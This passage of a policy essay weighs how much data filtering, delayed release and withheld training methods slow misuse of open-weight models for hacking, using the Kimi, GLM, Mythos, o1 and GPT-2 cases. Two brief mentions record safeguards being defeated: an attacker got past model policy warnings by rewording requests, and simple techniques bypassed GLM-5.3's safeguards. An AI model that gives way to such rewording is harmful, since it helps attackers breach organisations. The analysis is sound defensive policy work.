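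The model still did ordinary work well after filtering on this scale. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But the filtering probably made the model less useful to defenders too. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help more organisations secure their software, including older systems that rarely get attention. Securing software takes many of the same skills as attacking it.

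Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The absolute frontier includes closed models, so the principle allows an open-weight model to be far more capable than any earlier open-weight model, as long as it stays behind the best closed ones. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months.

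An assessment of marginal risk would also compare the model with those people can already download. The filtering made a difference by that standard too, because on Moonshot's test the unfiltered version did better than V4.1-Flash, another open model, and the released version did worse.

Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The company must have begun filtering its data before then, but it may have expected such rules.

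### People who convert a model in private

Stewardship at deployment does little to stop someone who privately converts a checkpoint to commit a crime. That person is the deployer, so Peng and colleagues' remedy would make the attacker responsible for preventing the attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI warns that the growing cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

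A defender of stewardship can reply that the developer of the starting checkpoint has already had the chance to test the model, filter its training data, and delay or refuse release. These measures also affect people who run the checkpoint unchanged, whereas a restriction on conversion methods would not. In the recorded cases where attackers used open-weight models, they apparently ran them unchanged.

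Developers could convert their own models as part of their tests, just as Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out what an attacker could do with it. If conversion costs about 0.3% as much as pretraining, as estimated earlier for Qwen3, few developers could object to the expense. But the test would cover only the methods known at the time, and people could later apply newer ones to the same weights.

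Data filtering offers protection only until someone trains the model on the missing material. That training can be expensive for a very large model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so updating every weight would take about 45 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Holding that much would require at least 156 B300 chips, which would cost about $800,000 a month to rent at the price given earlier. Training only a small set of added weights would be much cheaper.

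People can convert small models for a few thousand dollars, and an attacker with suitable data might spend no more than that to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. Filtering therefore gives the least protection to the models that are cheapest to convert, although these also tend to have the least hacking ability to restore. Refusals are no more durable, because further training can remove them too.

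Attackers can also choose another developer's checkpoint. Filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but an attacker who used V4.1-Flash instead would lose only 4.8 points compared with the unfiltered K3.1 Pro. People can keep using older models, such as GLM-5.3, whatever developers do with their next ones.

Partly because such models are available, Saxe wants defenders to have wide access to the best hosted ones. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. These advantages help only if defenders use them, and many organisations are slow even to install published fixes.

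The reply about starting checkpoints is therefore most convincing when one developer is well ahead of the other open-weight developers, since its decision then largely determines what an attacker can download and convert. When several developers have released models of similar ability, careful stewardship by one of them protects much less, because an attacker can start from the suitable checkpoint with the weakest safeguards.

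## Cases of limited release: what was delayed and for how long

Stewardship can't influence people who convert a model in private, so the alternative is to limit what they can obtain. Developers and governments have delayed or restricted weights, hosted access, training methods and research findings. Most of these limits lasted between two weeks and nine months, and few applied to a training method.

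### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a finding that attackers gain more would not by itself justify secrecy.

Attackers gain less from a paper if they would have discovered its contents themselves or heard them from each other. They also gain less if they lack the data, equipment or skill to use it. Defenders gain if the paper tells them something new, a remedy exists, and they can get the remedy to everyone who needs it.

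Publishing a software flaw often passes this test, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute the fix. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that can't be fixed with a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more often in AI research than in computer security.

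Generated code can target both kinds of weakness, since an exploit attacks software and a fake banking site abuses a customer's trust. But a training method doesn't expose any particular weakness, so Peng and colleagues' paper gives defenders nothing to fix, unlike a report of a browser flaw, which tells the developer what to repair. Defenders benefit only if they use the method themselves, for instance to build a cheaper model for checking code.

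Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a publication. An insight helps capable groups that would otherwise have narrowly missed it, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who can't pay for training. The alignment method would help people who can write the training code from the paper, want a diffusion model, and have some reason not to use a cheaper published conversion. Criminals seem unlikely to meet all three conditions, and any who did would save about $4,400 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by the earlier estimate.

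Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a whole line of methods instead of one paper. For example, some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because its text was hard to direct, but later models soon began to overcome that weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will publish soon anyway, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Under this advice, the question is whether to restrict cheap conversion and post-training in general, which is a much larger matter than one paper's settings.

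### The case for limiting methods

Publication is permanent. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that nobody owns the ideas in a conference paper. Researchers can expect to be cited, but they cannot stop anyone from applying their work.

A method also applies to checkpoints that appear after its publication, and the savings grow with the size of the model. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If someone converted it with as many tokens as Peng and colleagues used, the computation would be about

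(6 + 2) × 40 × 10⁹ × 7.9 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOP

At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, that would cost about $53,000. Without alignment, the cost would triple to about $158,000. The method would save about $105,000, compared with $4,400 on the small model. Nobody has shown that alignment works at this scale, and the estimate leaves out the difficulty of fitting such a large model into memory. Still, a saving that looks trivial when a paper comes out may become substantial later.

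Delay can also give defenders time. If they repair r flaws a day and a restriction keeps a capability from attackers for d days, they repair

r × d

flaws before the attackers catch up. This argument requires defenders to have something useful to do during the delay. With a software flaw, they can write the patch. With a training method, somebody would have to give them the method, or a model built with it, before everyone else.

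Researchers could do this without keeping the whole method secret. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing forms of disclosure, such as publishing the basic insight without the code, or preparing defensive tools and releasing those more widely. Peng and colleagues could have described alignment but withheld λ and their training code. But a competent imitator could have found a good value of λ with a few cheap trial runs, so withholding these details would have had little benefit.

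### The case against limiting methods

Other researchers may find the same method independently. The idea behind alignment had already appeared in work on image generators, and several groups were converting language models. When many people work on a problem with the same public tools, withholding one group's results may not delay the others much.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check developers' claims. Readers of Peng and colleagues' paper could see that the largest model's lead over Dream-7B disappeared with one attempt per problem. If Peng and colleagues had published only a claim of competitive performance, readers would have had to trust it. Developers also need to know the best methods for adapting a model when they test what an attacker could do with their weights. If those methods are secret, developers' tests will make the weights look safer than they are.

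A restriction would probably hurt small laboratories and defenders more than large companies. A company with hundreds of researchers can repeat the unpublished experiments, but a university group or the volunteers who maintain an open-source program often cannot. Most of the people who would lose access to a cheaper method don't want to attack anyone.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A method can fit on a few pages, and if a conference refuses to publish it, the authors can still post it elsewhere. Between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane interviewed members of the AI research community about attempts to control how they share their work. He found that these attempts had made slow progress and met considerable resistance, and concluded that the existing scientific field is an insecure foundation for such controls.

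These objections are weakest when one company has a method that greatly increases a model's hacking ability, few others are close to finding it, and defenders can use the resulting model first. Cheap conversion of small code models meets none of these conditions, though a new way of post-training the strongest models might meet all of them.

### What happened while developers waited

The main cases differ in what somebody withheld, and only one of them is mainly about a training method.

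| Case | What was limited | For how long | What happened meanwhile | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger models' weights | Nearly nine months | Students published a replica | Weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hosted access | Nearly five months before a comparable open-weight model | Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws | Access |
| US order, June 2026 | Hosted access to two Anthropic models | 19 days | Z.ai released GLM-5.2 | Access |
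| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Weights | Two weeks | Security partners tested the model | Weights |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Training method and full reasoning | About four months | Competitors built similar models | Methods |
| Cryptography findings, 2026 | Details of weaknesses | Days so far | The companies informed the US government | Research findings |

**GPT-2.** In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released those in stages, ending with the largest in November.

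By then, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. It came out in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had withheld the weights but described the method, so the delay lasted only until somebody else found enough computing power.

Other developers did not coordinate their releases with OpenAI. Salesforce published a comparable model immediately. A team at the University of Washington built Grover to generate fake news so that researchers could study the threat. For several months, the team gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, and then released them to everyone.

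OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to misuse. It is also unclear how defenders could have used the time, since they could do little to make people less willing to believe what they read. Grover could help detect generated articles, but its developers found that once they filtered out the ones it caught, the rest were harder to detect.

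**Claude Mythos Preview.** On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was offering Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted these organisations to find flaws in important software first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

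The length of the restriction depends on which later release is taken as its end. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public on 9 June, after about two months. The weights of GLM-5.3 became public in late August, nearly five months after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of comparable capabilities and credit the restriction with giving defenders a head start.

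Defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in a previous version.

Open-source projects fixed their flaws much more slowly. By the date of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects, and 75 had patches. A patch took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because they could not keep up. Anthropic's public ledger, as quoted in a notice on Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws of all severities as reported and 97 as patched.

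The security company VulnCheck (2026) checked the ledger again on 8 September, eleven days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then. Another 2,096 were with maintainers but had no confirmed fix, and 202 were fixed. The rate since May was therefore

(202 − 97) / 109 days ≈ 0.96 fixes a day

At that rate, maintainers would need about six years to fix the flaws already waiting for them.

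This calculation probably understates their progress, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. It also covers only part of the project. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a later total of 217 fixes as the project's result. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the repairs being counted.

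In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier disputes the number of fixes, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for refusing to release the details. If he is right about the model, the restriction withheld little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But outside tests found Mythos stronger at building attacks, and AISI reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Schneier's complaint about the withheld details is harder to answer, since outsiders still cannot check most of the findings.

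Reviewing flaws had become slower than finding them. In October, Anthropic reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company began offering scans to open-source projects that wanted them. VulnCheck objects in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that this shifts the checking to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

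Wider access to a weaker model may have led to more repairs in some places. Anthropic says business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The comparison with open source is unfair in one respect, because companies were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteer maintainers. But it suggests that a head start most helps organisations with enough staff to repair what they find.

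Evidence about attacks is less clear. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said that reported vulnerabilities had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited had not grown year over year. He took this as a sign of hype. It would also be consistent with the restriction having kept Mythos away from attackers, and there is no comparison group to show which explanation is right.

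On 12 June, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the government limited access to citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A later Lawfare analysis says both models returned on 1 July.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the day after the order. *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), published by The Context on an unsigned website, says Z.ai chose 5:21 as the release time because Anthropic had received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the open-weight release to 16 June.

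GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by several months on cyber tasks, so it could not fully replace what the order had withheld. But the order cut off both legitimate customers and potential attackers, and it gave people outside the United States a reason to prefer models that no American agency could switch off. Nobody has published evidence that the order prevented an attack, though 19 days would be a short time to look for such an effect.

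Two weeks after the order, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments cannot keep dangerous models from malicious people and should concentrate on improving security. He cites the unskilled attacker described earlier, who used two hosted models to break into at least 14 companies. The models raised only ten policy warnings in more than 1,000 sessions, and the attacker got past each one by rewording the request. Uren's argument is convincing against permanent limits, but it applies less to a delay of a few months, which can still be useful if defenders repair software during that time.

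**GLM-5.3.** Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. Axios reports that the company admitted it would lose control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai was already selling subscriptions and API access, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the delay mainly postponed private use.

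Two weeks was about the average time to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos. At the rate recorded in Anthropic's ledger, open-source maintainers would have completed about 13 fixes in that time. Z.ai could use the two weeks to test its own safeguards, but simple techniques later got past them, which suggests that it achieved little there. By October, Anthropic had moved to a more lasting system with three levels of access, in which security teams applied for the level that suited their work.

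### How long training methods stay secret

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of keeping training methods secret. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train this reasoning model to work through a problem at length before answering. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, OpenAI said that both more training and more thinking time improved the results. It did not publish the details of the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

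The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after the o1 preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. In DeepSeek's tests on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% and the full version of o1 solved 79.2%. Moonshot described a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5 model the same week.

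Secrecy may have delayed DeepSeek by less than those four months. The company had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, before o1 came out, so it may already have been working on a similar approach. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, those outputs may have helped DeepSeek even though OpenAI kept its training method secret.

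However, OpenAI's work began well before the September release. Reuters reported in November 2023 on a project called Q*, and later linked it to the work that became o1. R1 was released about 14 months after the first report. A company can probably keep a method to itself for longer while competitors cannot see its results. Once o1 was on sale, competitors knew the approach worked and roughly what to aim for.

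DeepSeek's paper made a larger difference to small groups. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the main effect on a number puzzle, using a small model and less than $30 of computing. Their model did not rival R1, but they no longer had to guess which training approach would work. Shevlane and Dafoe's theory predicts this, since DeepSeek could find the method itself and the smaller groups mostly needed somebody to publish it.

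The case therefore partly supports both sides. OpenAI could not stop a strong competitor from catching up, but poorly funded people had to wait until that competitor chose to publish. Keeping a method from attackers for longer would require every developer that discovered it to stay silent, including those in other countries that gain customers and prestige by being open.

Estimates from outside AI tend to be longer. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Edwin Mansfield (1985) studied 100 American companies and found that details of a new product or process generally reached competitors within about a year. Governments have sometimes kept mathematical methods secret for longer. A mathematician at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, devised an early form of public-key encryption in 1973, four years before American academics announced the equivalent RSA system. IBM researchers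 knew of differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking technique, by 1974, but academics did not publish it until 1990.

Far fewer people studied cryptography in the 1970s than work on AI today, so these longer periods are probably a poor guide to training methods. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests a delay closer to the o1 case. But this lag isn't a direct measure of secrecy, because followers also have less compute and can reach the same performance by other means.

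### The dispute over cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small team to continue the work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

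On 5 December, the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had published four other papers on cryptography. One described a new attack that, according to a panel of cryptographers, did not break the current US standards. Anthropic was therefore deciding case by case which results to publish.

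Delaying publication has a clearer purpose for a weakness in an encryption system than for a training method, because someone who knows about the weakness can warn the people who maintain the system, and they can move to another one. But replacing encryption across banks, governments and old devices can take years, so a short delay would help with the most important systems and leave many others exposed.

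Rediscovery is also a serious problem, because other developers' models may soon find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing discoveries carefully but against slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Pausing research would go further than delaying publication, and could keep defenders from learning about weaknesses that other groups were about to find.

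The dispute is too recent to show whether withholding the findings helps. It is also only indirectly relevant to code-model training, because the companies are withholding particular weaknesses, not their training methods. A rule based on this case would cover a paper on how to break a specific encryption system but would give little guidance on a paper about how to make training cheaper.

### Export law and published research

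Governments control exports of some technology, but US law largely exempts published research. The Export Administration Regulations generally exclude technology and software that are publicly available without restrictions on further distribution. This exclusion covers journal articles, papers from open conferences and material on public websites, although special rules apply to some encryption software. A separate exclusion covers fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted commercial or national security restrictions on publishing it.

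An American researcher can usually publish a training method without an export licence, but a company that keeps the same method secret and sends it to a foreign partner may need one if the method falls into a controlled category. The former US control on model weights similarly did not cover published weights.

The government has more power over closed models than over open ones. It could use export controls against Anthropic in June because the company had kept its models' weights private and controlled who used the models. If Anthropic had already posted the weights, the same controls would have had much less effect, both legally and in practice. To restrict a training method, officials would have to act before it was published, for example through classification or conditions on research funding. A general ban on publishing private research would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

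China's October 2026 draft would control exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. This suggests that a developer might need permission before first releasing a listed technology, whereas US law generally exempts publication. The draft could therefore delay a new open-weight model or an unpublished method, depending on how officials interpret it.

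Peng and colleagues' paper is already public, so it would generally fall outside the US regulations and qualify for the exemption in China's draft.
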